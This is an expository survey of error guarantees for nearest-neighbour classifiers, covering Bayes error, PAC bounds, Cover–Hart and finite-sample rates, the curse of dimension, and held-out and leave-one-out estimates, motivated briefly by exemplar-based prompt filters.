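# Generalisation guarantees for nearest-neighbour classifiers under distribution shift

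## Nearest-neighbour classification and the terms of an error bound

Nearest-neighbour classification is a machine learning method that labels a new input according to the labels of the most similar stored examples. If the stored emails most similar to a new email are all spam, the new email is labelled spam. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea to the *Book of Optics*, in which the scholar Alhazen used it in the early eleventh century to explain how people recognise objects. In Alhazen's version, an object too different from everything seen before got no label. Mathematical analysis of the method began in 1951 with a technical report by the statisticians Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges. Much of this analysis concerns how often the method mislabels new inputs.

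An exemplar-based filter uses nearest-neighbour classification to allow or block an input according to its distance from stored examples. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) describes such a filter for language model prompts. Anyone who relies on such a filter has reason to want a guarantee, because red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) shows only that the attacks tried have failed, as *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) points out.

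### The k-NN rule

An exemplar is a stored, labelled example. Comparing a new input with the exemplars requires a measure of distance. For text or images, a model usually first converts each item into a vector, a list of numbers called the item's embedding. The distance is then often the straight-line distance between two embeddings.

The k-nearest-neighbour rule, or k-NN, finds the k exemplars closest to the new input and takes a majority vote of their labels. With two labels, 0 and 1, it amounts to

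label(x) = 1 if (Y₁ + … + Yₖ)/k ≥ 1/2, and 0 otherwise,

where Yᵢ is the label of the i-th nearest exemplar. When k is 1 the rule simply copies the label of the closest exemplar, and the usual name is 1-NN.

In an example small enough to work by hand, the embedding has two coordinates, the query is at (2, 2), and there are six exemplars.

| Exemplar | Position | Distance from query | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
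| A | (2, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (4, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| C | (0, 1) | 2.24 | 0 |
| D | (5, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| E | (2, 6) | 4 | 1 |
| F | (5, 6) | 5 | 0 |

With k = 1, only A counts, and the query gets label 1. With k = 3, B and C outvote A, and the label is 0. With k = 5, the label is 1 again. With k = 6, all the exemplars vote on every query, so every input gets the same label.

The embedding matters as much as k. If a different model tripled the second coordinate of every point, including the query, A would lie at distance 3 from the query and B would stay at 2. The 1-NN answer would then change from 1 to 0, even though the exemplars' labels stayed the same.

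Chen and Shah explain the choice of k as a compromise. Individual labels are noisy, so a larger k makes the vote steadier. But it also brings in exemplars from farther away, whose labels may have little to do with the query. Having more exemplars reduces this problem, because the k nearest then tend to lie closer to the query.

### Error rate, Bayes error and excess error

A classifier has no error rate in the abstract. It has one on a stated population of inputs, which the theory describes by a probability distribution P over pairs (X, Y) of an input and its true label. The error rate of a classifier h is the probability that it mislabels a new pair from P:

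R(h) = Pr(h(X) ≠ Y).

Even a classifier chosen with full knowledge of P may be unable to bring this error to zero, because the input may not determine the label. The regression function η(x) is the probability that an input x has label 1. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives two reasons why η(x) can lie strictly between 0 and 1. First, people who label emails as spam by hand sometimes make mistakes, so identical emails can get different labels. Second, the classes may overlap. For example, when guessing sex from height alone, the probability that someone 1.70 metres tall is male might be 0.6, and then any guess at that height will be wrong at least 40% of the time.

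The best policy is to choose the likelier label at every input. This is the Bayes classifier:

h*(x) = 1 if η(x) ≥ 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

At an input x, the Bayes classifier errs with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The average of this quantity over inputs from P is the Bayes error, R*, and no classifier that sees the same inputs can have a lower error rate. If an embedding model maps a harmful and a harmless prompt to the same vector, the Bayes error is higher for classifiers that see only the embeddings than for those that see the prompts.

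Excess error is the difference R(h) − R*. Chen and Shah prove an exact formula for a classifier's excess error at a single input x. It is zero if the classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier there and |2η(x) − 1| if it disagrees. The proof only compares two error probabilities. If η(x) = 0.9, for example, predicting 1 is wrong 10% of the time and predicting 0 is wrong 90% of the time, and the difference is 0.8, or 2 × 0.9 − 1. If η(x) = 1/2, both predictions are equally likely to be wrong, so disagreeing adds no error.

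Suppose that inputs come in three kinds: 50% have η = 0.95, 30% have η = 0.1, and 20% have η = 0.6. The Bayes error is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 13.5%. A classifier that disagrees with the Bayes classifier only on the third kind has an error rate of 17.5%. It disagrees on a fifth of all inputs, but its excess error is only 4 percentage points because η is close to 1/2 on those inputs. This is why much of the work in proofs about k-NN concerns the decision boundary, the set of inputs where η(x) = 1/2.

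Calculating any of these quantities requires knowing P, which is unknown. We have only a sample from P, and we can use it to draw conclusions about P only if we know something about how the sample was generated.

### Independent and exchangeable samples

The usual assumption is that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. Around 1900, Emanuel Czuber's students produced such data by drawing a ball from an urn of six, writing down its number, putting it back and drawing again, as Shafer and Vovk (2007) recount in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*. No draw affected the next, and the urn never changed. A pollster who interviews all five members of one household violates independence, because the first answer gives a fair idea of the other four.

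The assumption is sometimes reasonable in machine learning. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf accept it for a large collection of handwritten digits from many writers. They reject it for drug discovery. Because laboratory tests are so expensive, chemists hand-pick the compounds to test, so the labelled compounds are not a random sample. They also note that the standard theory keeps P fixed over time, which rules out covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but η stays the same.

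Some guarantees need only a weaker property called exchangeability. Examples are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so that an example's position in the sequence carries no information. Every i.i.d. sample is exchangeable, but the elements of an exchangeable sequence are identically distributed without necessarily being independent (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). For example, if five numbered tiles are drawn from a bag one at a time without replacement, the draws are dependent, because anyone who knows the contents of the bag and has seen four tiles can name the fifth. The draws are still exchangeable, because every order of the tiles was equally likely at the start.

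Shafer and Vovk use two coins to show where the dependence can come from. One coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and the other lands tails with probability 0.9. Someone picks one of the two at random and tosses it twice. Two heads have probability 0.41, and so do two tails, while heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads have probability 0.09 each. The order of the results doesn't change their probability, so the tosses are exchangeable. They are far from independent, because the first toss is strong evidence about which coin was picked.

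Daily temperatures from January to July in a northern country are not exchangeable, because they follow a warming trend and would almost never occur in reverse order. Data collected over time often have a trend, though it may be less obvious than the seasons.

### How to read a PAC bound

Most finite-sample guarantees in this field are PAC bounds, short for "probably approximately correct". For a classifier h_S built from a sample S of n examples, a typical one has the form

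with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, R(h_S) ≤ B(S, δ),

where B is some expression that usually shrinks as n grows. There are two separate probabilities in this line. *Symbolic Abstractions From Data*, a 2021 paper on PAC learning, has a good name for a statement of this kind: a "double probability inequality".

The outer probability is over the draw of the sample S. Until the exemplars are collected, S is random, and so are the classifier and the value of B. The failure probability δ covers the chance of drawing a sample so unrepresentative of P that the inequality is false. If a thousand teams each collected their own exemplars from the same P and applied the same bound with δ = 0.05, on average at most 50 would get a false bound, and nothing in the bound would identify which teams they were. δ does not account for wrong assumptions. If the proof requires an i.i.d. sample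 and the sample was not i.i.d., the 95% figure is no longer justified.

The inner probability is the error rate R on the next input. The sample is already fixed, and so is the classifier, so only the new pair (X, Y) drawn from P is random.

The user chooses δ. A smaller value makes failure rarer and the bound looser, though van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, notes that in typical bounds the price grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. A simple test shows how cheap this can be. Suppose a team fixes a classifier, tries it on 1,000 fresh inputs from P and counts 40 errors. Hoeffding's inequality, a classical result about averages of independent quantities, gives

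R(h) ≤ 0.04 + √(ln(1/δ)/2000)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test inputs. For δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 7.9%. For δ = 0.001 it is 9.9%. Cutting the risk of an unlucky draw fifty-fold costs the team two percentage points.

Because R is an average over P, a bound on R does not bound the error on a single input. Suppose a filter misclassifies every prompt in one rare language, which makes up 2% of the traffic, and classifies all other prompts correctly. Its overall error rate is 2%, so a bound of 2% on R holds, even though the error rate for a person who writes in that language is 100%.

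The 95% in a confidence statement has a similar limit. It describes the procedure before the data arrive, which is why Shafer and Vovk write that "Confidence says less than probability". Their example is conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels and aims to include the true one 95% of the time. With two possible labels, the set will sometimes contain both, which makes it certainly right, and it can also be empty, which makes it certainly wrong. The method can still be right in 95% of cases overall, but someone who sees an empty set would be foolish to give it a 95% probability of containing the true label.

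### Three questions that a guarantee can answer

People use "guarantee" for answers to three different questions about a nearest-neighbour classifier, and a good answer to one may not help with another.

Bounds on excess error limit how much more often a rule is wrong than the best possible classifier. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, the k-NN rule and the Bayes classifier disagree on a new input with probability at most δ plus the probability of a region around the decision boundary. The excess error is at most the probability of disagreement, so the same figure bounds it. Such a theorem helps explain when and why the method works, but it doesn't give a filter's overall error rate. For example, if the Bayes error is 40%, a rule with an excess error of 1 point is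 wrong 41% of the time. The bounds also depend on quantities that are hard to estimate from real data, such as the smoothness of η or the probability of landing near the boundary, which Chen and Shah report as a major criticism of the general theory.

A statement of how high a particular classifier's error is must give a number that someone can compute, such as the 7.9% above, and need not refer to the Bayes error. The standard method, which *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) sets out in its background material, bounds the true error rate by the error rate on the training sample plus a margin ε. For 1-NN, the training error is useless by itself. Each exemplar is its own nearest neighbour, so barring ties the rule makes no mistakes on its own exemplars even if their labels are pure noise. Any information about the true error must therefore come from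 the margin or from some other way of using the data.

The hardest of the three questions is whether the label of a particular input is correct, which is what a person wants to know when a filter has just let a suspicious prompt through. Chen and Shah give a result for a fixed input x. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the share of 1s among the k nearest labels lies within ε of η(x), provided that k is at least of order (1/ε²) log(1/δ) and that enough exemplars fall within a critical distance of x. That distance depends on how quickly η changes around x, which is unknown. The result also bounds only the error in estimating η(x), so the predicted label can be wrong even when the estimate is exact. At a height of 1.70 metres, for example, the guess "male" is wrong four times in ten even if η is known perfectly. The condition on nearby exemplars is hardest to meet for unusual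 inputs. If the data follow a bell curve, most exemplars lie near the middle, and for an x far out in the tail even the nearest ones may be too distant to be much use in predicting its label.

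## Bounds on the gap between nearest neighbours and the best possible classifier

The oldest theorem about the error rate of 1-NN is from Cover and Hart (1967), *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*. They proved that with two labels, as the number of training examples goes to infinity, the error rate approaches a limit of at most 2R*(1 − R*), where R* is the Bayes error. This bound is 1.98% when R* is 1% and 48% when R* is 40%.

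### The limit with unlimited data

The proof takes a few lines. As exemplars accumulate, the one nearest to a new input x gets so close that its own chance of having label 1 is practically η(x). (Cover and Hart assumed that η is continuous at x, or that x has a positive probability of its own, in which case exemplars eventually land exactly on it.) The nearest exemplar's label and the true label of x are then two independent tosses of the same biased coin. 1-NN errs when the tosses differ, which has probability

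η(x)(1 − η(x)) + (1 − η(x))η(x) = 2η(x)(1 − η(x)).

The Bayes classifier errs at x with probability r(x) = min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). 1-NN errs there with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)), which equals 2r(x)(1 − r(x)) because r(x) is either η(x) or 1 − η(x). Averaging over all inputs gives 2E[r] − 2E[r²]. Since E[r] = R* and the average of a square is at least the square of the average, this error is at most 2R*(1 − R*).

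The earlier example with three kinds of input, where η was 0.95, 0.1 and 0.6, had a Bayes error of 13.5%. The 1-NN limit for that population is 19.75%, and the theorem's upper bound is 23.4%. The limit equals the bound only when r is the same at every input. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, repeats the original paper's interpretation of the factor of two, which is that, in a sense, the nearest neighbour contains half the information about the label that an infinite sample does.

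A larger fixed k recovers more of it. For odd k, the limit is at most (1 + √(2/k)) times R*, so a vote among 201 neighbours ends up no more than 10% above the Bayes error in relative terms. To reach R* itself, k has to grow with the sample. Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, gave general conditions under which a rule is consistent, meaning that its error rate approaches R*. For k-NN on vectors of finite dimension they come down to two requirements:

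k → ∞ and k/n → 0.

As the sample size n grows, k should grow too, so that the vote becomes less variable, but k/n should shrink, so that the neighbours stay close to the query. Setting k = √n meets both conditions. With a million training examples, this gives 1,000 neighbours, or 0.1% of the sample.

Stone's result holds for every distribution P, however erratic η is. But it describes the limit as n grows with P fixed, so it gives no sample size at which the error rate is close to R*. Deriving such a sample size requires a further assumption about P.

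### A bound for a finite sample

The simplest assumption is that η changes slowly. The function η is c-Lipschitz if

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ c‖x − x′‖

for all pairs of inputs. With c = 1, for example, two inputs at distance 0.1 can differ by at most 0.1 in their chance of having label 1. Cesa-Bianchi (2024), in *Risk Analysis for Nearest-Neighbor*, proves that if η is c-Lipschitz and all inputs lie in the cube [−1, 1]^d, then the error rate of 1-NN with n i.i.d. exemplars satisfies

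E[R(h_S)] ≤ 2R* + 4c√d · n^(−1/(d+1)).

The same bound therefore holds on the unit cube, which lies inside the larger one. It is weaker than a PAC bound because its left-hand side is an average over samples. Markov's inequality can convert it into a PAC bound, but for δ = 0.05 this multiplies the right-hand side by 20, so an expected error of 5% becomes a vacuous bound of 100%.

The proof has five steps, and two of them use i.i.d. sampling.

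1. Fix the positions of the new input x and its nearest exemplar x′. Their labels differ with probability η(x)(1 − η(x′)) + (1 − η(x))η(x′). This uses i.i.d. sampling, because the two labels must be independent and the same function η must govern old and new examples.
2. Replace η(x′) by η(x). The Lipschitz condition limits the cost to c‖x − x′‖, which leaves at most 2r(x) + c‖x − x′‖. Averaging gives 2R* plus c times the expected distance to the nearest exemplar.
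3. Cut the cube into cells of side ε. If x shares its cell with an exemplar, the nearest exemplar is at most ε√d away. If not, it may be as far away as the cube's diagonal, 2√d.
4. Take a cell with probability p. The new input lands in it with probability p, and all n exemplars miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Both happen with probability p(1 − p)^n, which is never more than 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. This uses i.i.d. sampling in full. Independence allows the multiplication, and the identical distribution puts the same p in both factors.
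5. Add up the (2/ε)^d cells. The expected distance is at most √d(ε + (2/(en))(2/ε)^d), and the choice ε = 2n^(−1/(d+1)) balances the two terms.

Step 4 is the most important step in the argument. A cell where new inputs often land is very likely to contain at least one exemplar. With 1,000 exemplars, a cell with 1% of the probability is empty in about one sample out of 23,000. Cells with p = 1/n are empty 37% of the time, but few new inputs land in them. The argument fails if new inputs come from a different distribution, because they may often land in a cell that the exemplars never reach.

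Substituting ε gives a constant of 2 + 2/e, or about 2.74, which Cesa-Bianchi rounds up to 4. The larger constant covers the case where cells of side ε do not fit evenly into the cube.

### The cost of dimension

With c = 1, two dimensions and a million exemplars, the extra term is 4 × √2 × 0.01, or about 0.057. So the error rate of 1-NN, averaged over samples, is at most twice the Bayes error plus 5.7 percentage points.

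Sentence embeddings commonly have d = 384 dimensions. With a million exemplars, the extra term is then about 76, and any value above 1 makes the bound vacuous. Reducing the term to 0.1 takes (40√384)^385 exemplars, or about 10^1114. With the sharper constant of 2.74, it still takes about 10^1051.

These figures also depend on setting c = 1, which may be too low. If one input is certain to have label 1 and another, at distance 0.2, is certain to have label 0, then c is at least 5. With c = 5, the term for a million exemplars rises to 0.28 even in two dimensions.

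No better proof or algorithm can remove the exponential growth. To see why, suppose c = 2 and inputs are uniform on the grid of points in the unit cube where each coordinate is 0, 1/2 or 1. The grid has 3^d points, and any two are at least 1/2 apart, so every assignment of the labels 0 and 1 satisfies the Lipschitz condition. If a separate coin toss permanently fixes each point's label, the Bayes error is zero because an input's position determines its label.

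A sample of at most 3^d/2 examples, however, leaves at least half of the grid unseen, and any learning rule is right only half the time on unseen points. Its error rate averaged over the coin tosses is therefore at least 1/4, so its error rate on at least one labelling is also at least 1/4. For general c, the same construction shows that a rule needs about (c + 1)^d/2 examples to guarantee an error rate below 1/4 on every labelling. For c = 2 and d = 384, that is about 10^183 examples.

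The usual reply is that real data do not fill the cube. Embeddings may lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are coordinates, and then most cells in the proof have no probability and drop out of the count. One way to make this precise is the doubling dimension, the smallest D such that 2^D balls of half the radius can cover any ball in the space. If no two inputs are more than 1 apart, there is a bound for k-NN of the form

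E[R(h_S)] ≤ (1 + √(8/k))R* + (6c + k) · n^(−1/(D+1)),

in which the number of coordinates no longer appears.

The improvement is large, but the bound is still usable only if D is very small. With c = 1 and k = 10, reducing the last term to 0.1 takes about 4 million exemplars for D = 2, 17 trillion for D = 5 and 10^24 for D = 10. Low intrinsic dimension may well explain why nearest neighbours work on embeddings, but it doesn't give a useful bound on the error for samples of ordinary size.

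### The effective boundary

The Lipschitz constant c has to cover the steepest change in η anywhere, even where the change doesn't affect the best prediction. If η jumps from 0.7 to 1, for instance, c is infinite, although the best prediction is 1 on both sides of the jump. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta avoid this problem by considering only inputs where the vote is in doubt, and by measuring a neighbourhood's size by the share of the population it contains.

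Consider all balls centred on an input x that hold up to a share p of the population, where p is slightly more than k/n. The k nearest exemplars will probably fall within such a ball, and their vote estimates the average of η over it. Suppose that η(x) is above 1/2 and that the average is at least 1/2 + Δ in every one of these balls. Then x belongs to the effective interior of class 1. The effective interior of class 0 is the mirror image, and all other inputs make up the effective boundary. This is the region in the bound from the previous section, by which k-NN and the Bayes classifier disagree on a new input with probability at most δ plus the probability of the region. The exact settings are

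p = (k/n) / (1 − √((4/k) ln(2/δ))) and Δ = √((1/k) ln(2/δ)),

with Δ capped at 1/2.

An input in an effective interior can still get the wrong label, but only if too few exemplars land in the ball, so that the vote draws on more distant ones, or if the average of the labels used in the vote differs from the average of η by more than Δ. Standard inequalities for independent draws bound the probability of each event, so this proof also relies on i.i.d. sampling. For any given input, the probability that at least one occurs is at most δ². By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, these events affect at most a share δ of new inputs. This is why δ appears in both the confidence level and the bound.

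The formula for p makes sense only if k is greater than 4 ln(2/δ). With δ = 0.05 that means at least 15 neighbours, so in this form the theorem doesn't cover 1-NN.

### Smoothness and margin conditions

To turn the effective boundary into a rate, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta assume that η is smooth relative to the population:

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L · (probability of the ball around x that reaches to x′)^α.

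Under this condition, η may change abruptly over a short distance if many inputs lie within it, and the effective boundary contains only inputs where η is within Δ + Lp^α of 1/2. How many inputs that is depends on a margin condition, also known as a noise condition. It requires that, for every t,

Pr(|η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^β.

A larger β means fewer doubtful inputs.

For example, if inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x, then α, L and β all equal 1, and C = 2. The table shows what the theorem gives for a million exemplars and δ = 0.05.

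| k | Population share p | Δ | Cap on the effective boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.016% | 0.192 | 38.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.11% | 0.061 | 12.4% |
| 10,000 | 1.04% | 0.019 | 5.9% |
| 100,000 | 10.1% | 0.006 | 21.5% |

Noise in the vote dominates when k is small, but a large k widens the neighbourhood so much that η may vary a good deal inside it. In this symmetrical example, the variation on the two sides of x largely cancels, and the true effective boundary is smaller than the cap, especially for large k. The best k is of order n^(2α/(2α+1)), which here is n^(2/3), or 10,000.

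Disagreements inside the effective boundary are also cheap. At k = 10,000, η is within 0.03 of 1/2 there, so following the wrong side costs at most 6 points of error at any input. The region as a whole adds at most 0.35 percentage points to the excess error. The general rate reflects both effects, the small number of doubtful inputs and the low price of getting them wrong. With the best k, the expected excess error is at most a constant times

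n^(−α(β+1)/(2α+1)).

Chaudhuri and Dasgupta also prove a lower bound for k-NN. The expected probability of disagreement is at least a fixed fraction of the probability of a region that, for smooth η, closely resembles the effective boundary. The region therefore describes fairly well where these disagreements tend to occur. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) restates the theorem and applies it to language models that work from labelled examples in their prompts.

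The rate still depends on dimension. If η is Lipschitz in d dimensions and the density of inputs stays above some positive level, α is 1/d and the rate is n^(−(β+1)/(d+2)). With β = 1 and d = 384, halving the excess error takes 2^193 times as many exemplars, a factor of about 10^58. An α of 1/384 hardly restricts η, since with L = 1 it allows η to differ by 0.96 between two inputs even if the ball between them holds only a millionth of the population.

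An even stronger condition is that η never comes within some distance Δ* of 1/2. The probability of disagreement is then at most 2e^(−an), where a = (Δ*)^(2+1/α)/(8(2L)^(1/α)). This bound decays exponentially in n, but for Δ* = 0.4, L = 1 and α = 1/384, a is about 10^−270, so the bound is vacuous for any sample that anyone could collect.

### Inputs in the tails

Requiring the density to stay above a positive level excludes even the normal distribution, whose density approaches zero in both tails. In *Classification with the Nearest Neighbor Rule in General Finite Dimensional Spaces*, Gadat, Klein and Marteau (2014) study nearest-neighbour classification without this condition. They first confirm that, when the condition holds and η is Lipschitz, k-NN with k = n^(2/(d+2)) attains the rate n^(−(β+1)/(d+2)), and that no other rule can improve on this rate in the worst case.

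When the density can approach zero, the bounds need two replacement assumptions. Under the minimal mass assumption, the population around an input is not much sparser than the density at that input suggests. The tail assumption limits the total probability of the regions where the density is low. If either is missing, smoothness and a margin condition are not enough: for any classification rule and any sample size, there is a distribution on which the excess error is as close as you like to 4^(−β), which is 25 percentage points when β = 1. Stone's theorem still holds, because a large enough sample makes the excess error small on any one of these distributions, but no single sample size works for all of them. In the hard cases, η repeatedly crosses 1/2 far out in the tail, where there are too few exemplars to estimate it.

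Under both assumptions, the best possible rate depends on how heavy the tail is. In one dimension with β = 1, cutting the excess error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many exemplars when the density stays above a positive level. It takes about 100 times as many for a light tail such as that of the Laplace distribution, and at least 316 times as many for a tail as heavy as that of the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than a bell curve does.

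Gadat and colleagues also show that using the same k for all inputs is a poor choice here. Their bound for ordinary k-NN falls short of the best rate for light tails, but they reach that rate, up to a logarithmic factor, by using fewer neighbours where the density is lower. In a simulation with Cauchy-distributed inputs and 1,000 exemplars, this change reduced the mean excess error from 2.3 to 1.4 percentage points. But this rule needs an estimate of the density at each query, and they left open the effect of errors in that estimate.

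### Beyond vectors

Nearest-neighbour classifiers need only a distance between inputs, so they can be used on strings or curves, which may not have a fixed number of coordinates. In such spaces, consistency can fail. *On k-nearest-neighbor regression in metric spaces* (Györfi, Pestov and colleagues, 2026) recalls distributions on a space of infinite sequences for which k-NN never approaches the Bayes error, even though the inputs determine their labels and k meets both of Stone's requirements. It also recalls a Gaussian distribution in infinitely many dimensions and a set of inputs that has positive probability but makes up close to none of the probability in any small enough ball, even one centred on a member of the set. If exactly the members of this set have label 1, the average label in a ball around each member tends to 0 as the ball shrinks.

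k-NN itself causes the failure, since other rules are consistent in these spaces, including one that averages the labels within fixed cells. k-NN uses a different neighbourhood for each query, and some training points may appear in far too many of these neighbourhoods. Györfi and colleagues measure this with a selection density, which compares how often k-NN picks neighbours from a given place with how often inputs occur there. Stone's argument requires a single bound on this density that holds everywhere and for all sample sizes, but they show that for 0/1 labels a bound on its mean square is enough, provided that ties in distance have probability zero.

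Whether Cover and Hart's factor-of-two bound holds also depends on the metric space. *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (2025) gives conditions on a complete metric space that are equivalent to the limiting error of 1-NN being at most 2R* under every distribution.

Embeddings have finitely many coordinates, so Stone's theorem applies to them. But the geometric argument behind it only bounds the selection density by about 4.86^d, which is roughly 10^264 for d = 384. Consistency therefore holds in 384 dimensions, but it has little bearing on a sample of a million.

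*Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) does not assume i.i.d. sampling. Its main bounds concern the lowest error any rule could achieve on the given finite dataset. Extending them to new inputs still requires probabilistic assumptions.

### Constants that the sample does not reveal

Together, these theorems give a good account of when nearest neighbours work, which is when η is smooth relative to the population, few inputs have η close to 1/2, the data have low intrinsic dimension and the tails are light. But to calculate a numerical bound, a user has to supply c or L, α, β and C, a dimension, and, for most of the bounds, R*.

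The user cannot tell from the sample how large the Lipschitz constant c is, and the bound can change greatly with it. Suppose a million exemplars in two dimensions are consistent with c = 1, which makes the extra term 0.057. Now add a pocket of inputs with the opposite label that has probability 10^−8 and is so sharp that η goes from 0 to 1 within a distance of 0.001. In 99% of samples, no exemplar falls in the pocket, and the data look exactly as before. The classifier's true error rate changes by at most 10^−8, but c is now at least 1,000, so the extra term is at least 57.

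Such a pocket barely affects Chaudhuri and Dasgupta's bound, because it contains so little of the population. The bound depends on how many inputs have η close to 1/2, and a single label at each position is not enough to tell whether η there is 0.5 or 0.9. Pooling nearby labels makes it possible to tell only if the smoothness of η is known.

The Bayes error R* is no easier to determine. If the error rate of 1-NN has converged to 10%, Cover and Hart's theorem implies only that R* lies between about 5.3% and 10%. The user must measure the 10% to get this range, and that measurement is more useful than R* for a guarantee on this particular classifier.

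## Error bounds computed from the sample itself

The theorems so far depend on quantities that cannot be determined from a sample, such as the Lipschitz constant. Other methods compute a numerical bound using only labelled examples and a chosen δ. They assume only i.i.d. sampling and work for any η.

### Why counting classifiers fails

The best-known computable bounds count the classifiers that a learning method could produce. Suppose there are N of them, all fixed before anyone sees the data. Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between training error and true error for each one. Adding up the N failure probabilities then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every gap is at most

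√(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)).

This bound covers whichever classifier the method picks. For a million classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 3 percentage points.

For an infinite class, the bound uses the number of ways the class can label n points. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, the number of labellings grows only polynomially with n, so its logarithm grows slowly and the gap between training error and true error shrinks as n increases.

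1-NN can produce any labelling of any n distinct points by storing the points with those labels, so its VC dimension is infinite (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Nisnevitch, 2014, *Near-optimal sample compression for nearest neighbors*). With 2ⁿ labellings, the expression above is at least √(ln 2/2), or about 59 percentage points, for every n. No better way of counting labellings could give a small bound for every distribution, because 1-NN makes no training errors even when the labels are pure noise.

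A useful bound therefore has to test the classifier on labels that it has not stored.

### Held-out data

The simplest method is to keep some labelled examples out of the classifier and test it on them. Let h be the finished classifier, and let the m test examples be independent draws from P. On each of them h errs with probability R(h), so counting its errors is like counting heads in m tosses of a biased coin. If R̂ is the share of test examples that h mislabels, Hoeffding's inequality gives

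|R(h) − R̂| ≤ √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the range is ±1.4 points. The dimension, k and the number of exemplars do not appear in the formula.

Only the test examples need to be sampled i.i.d. The exemplars can come from anywhere, including a hand-picked list, provided that the test examples did not influence the choice of exemplars, k or embedding.

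Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the noisiest coin, which lands heads half the time. The Clopper–Pearson bound is tighter because it uses the exact binomial distribution. If h makes x errors on m test examples, the upper bound on R(h) is the value of p that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ˣ C(m, i) pⁱ(1 − p)^(m−i) = δ,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. The left-hand side is the probability of x or fewer errors when the true error rate is p. Any larger p would make a result this good less likely than δ. When x = 0 the equation reduces to (1 − p)^m = δ, and p is about ln(1/δ)/m, or 3/m for δ = 0.05.

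The table compares upper bounds for 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05. The Hoeffding figures use ln(1/δ) instead of ln(2/δ) because we need only a one-sided bound.

| Errors in 10,000 | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 2.22% | 1.18% |
| 1,000 | 11.22% | 10.5% |

The difference is greatest for accurate classifiers. In the earlier example with 40 errors in 1,000 tests, Hoeffding's bound was 7.9%, and Clopper–Pearson gives 5.2%.

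Comparing several classifiers on the same test set widens the error bound modestly. A team that tries 20 values of k and keeps the best can divide δ by 20, which widens the Hoeffding range for 10,000 examples from ±1.4 to ±1.8 points. This is valid only if the team fixed the 20 values before looking at the test results.

The main cost is that the test examples cannot serve as exemplars. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, observe that statisticians rarely have spare labelled examples, and that those who did would add them to the data. They therefore ask what happens if someone tests a classifier on s held-out examples and then puts those examples back. For the full classifier, built from all n examples, the probability that the test result is off by ε or more is at most

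2e^(−sε²/2) + 2sk/(nε).

The second term accounts for returning the held-out examples to the classifier, which can change a prediction only if one of them is among the k nearest to the new input. With a million examples, k = 1 and δ = 0.05, holding out about 1,700 gives the narrowest range, ±8.1 percentage points. A larger test set would reduce the noise in the error estimate, but returning it would change the classifier more.

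### Leave-one-out estimates

Leave-one-out estimation uses every example both as an exemplar and as a test case. It classifies each of the n examples using the other n − 1, and the error estimate is the share of examples mislabelled.

The n leave-one-out tests are not independent, because they share almost all their training examples. As an extreme case, suppose fair coin tosses assign labels to 100 examples and happen to give 50 of each label, and k is 99. When an example is removed, the remaining examples cast 49 votes for its label and 50 for the other, so it is misclassified. The leave-one-out error is therefore 100%, although the true error rate is 50%.

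Such failures are rare when k is small. Devroye and Wagner give a bound from earlier work on the mean squared gap between the leave-one-out estimate and the error rate of the full classifier:

E[(estimate − R)²] ≤ (1 + 6k)/n.

The proof depends on how often removing one example changes the prediction at a new input. That can happen only if the removed example is among the input's k nearest neighbours. Under i.i.d. sampling, every example is equally likely to be one of them, so the prediction changes with probability at most k/n. This step requires the examples to come from P, which the bound for held-out data does not require.

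Chebyshev's inequality turns the mean square into a range of ±√((1 + 6k)/(nδ)). For k = 1 and δ = 0.05, that is ±11.8 percentage points with 10,000 exemplars and ±1.2 with a million. The range does not depend on the dimension, and the classifier keeps the whole sample. Its weakness is that it grows as 1/√δ, so with a million exemplars and δ = 10⁻⁶ it exceeds 100 percentage points.

Devroye and Wagner wanted a bound that tightens exponentially with n. They proved that the estimate is off by ε or more with probability at most

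2e^(−nε²/18) + 6e^(−nε³/(108k(γ_d + 2))),

where γ_d is the largest number of distinct points in d dimensions that can share the same nearest neighbour. It is 2 on a line and 6 in a plane, and in general at most 3^d − 1. The constant matters because a single badly labelled exemplar can cause a leave-one-out error at every point that has it as nearest neighbour.

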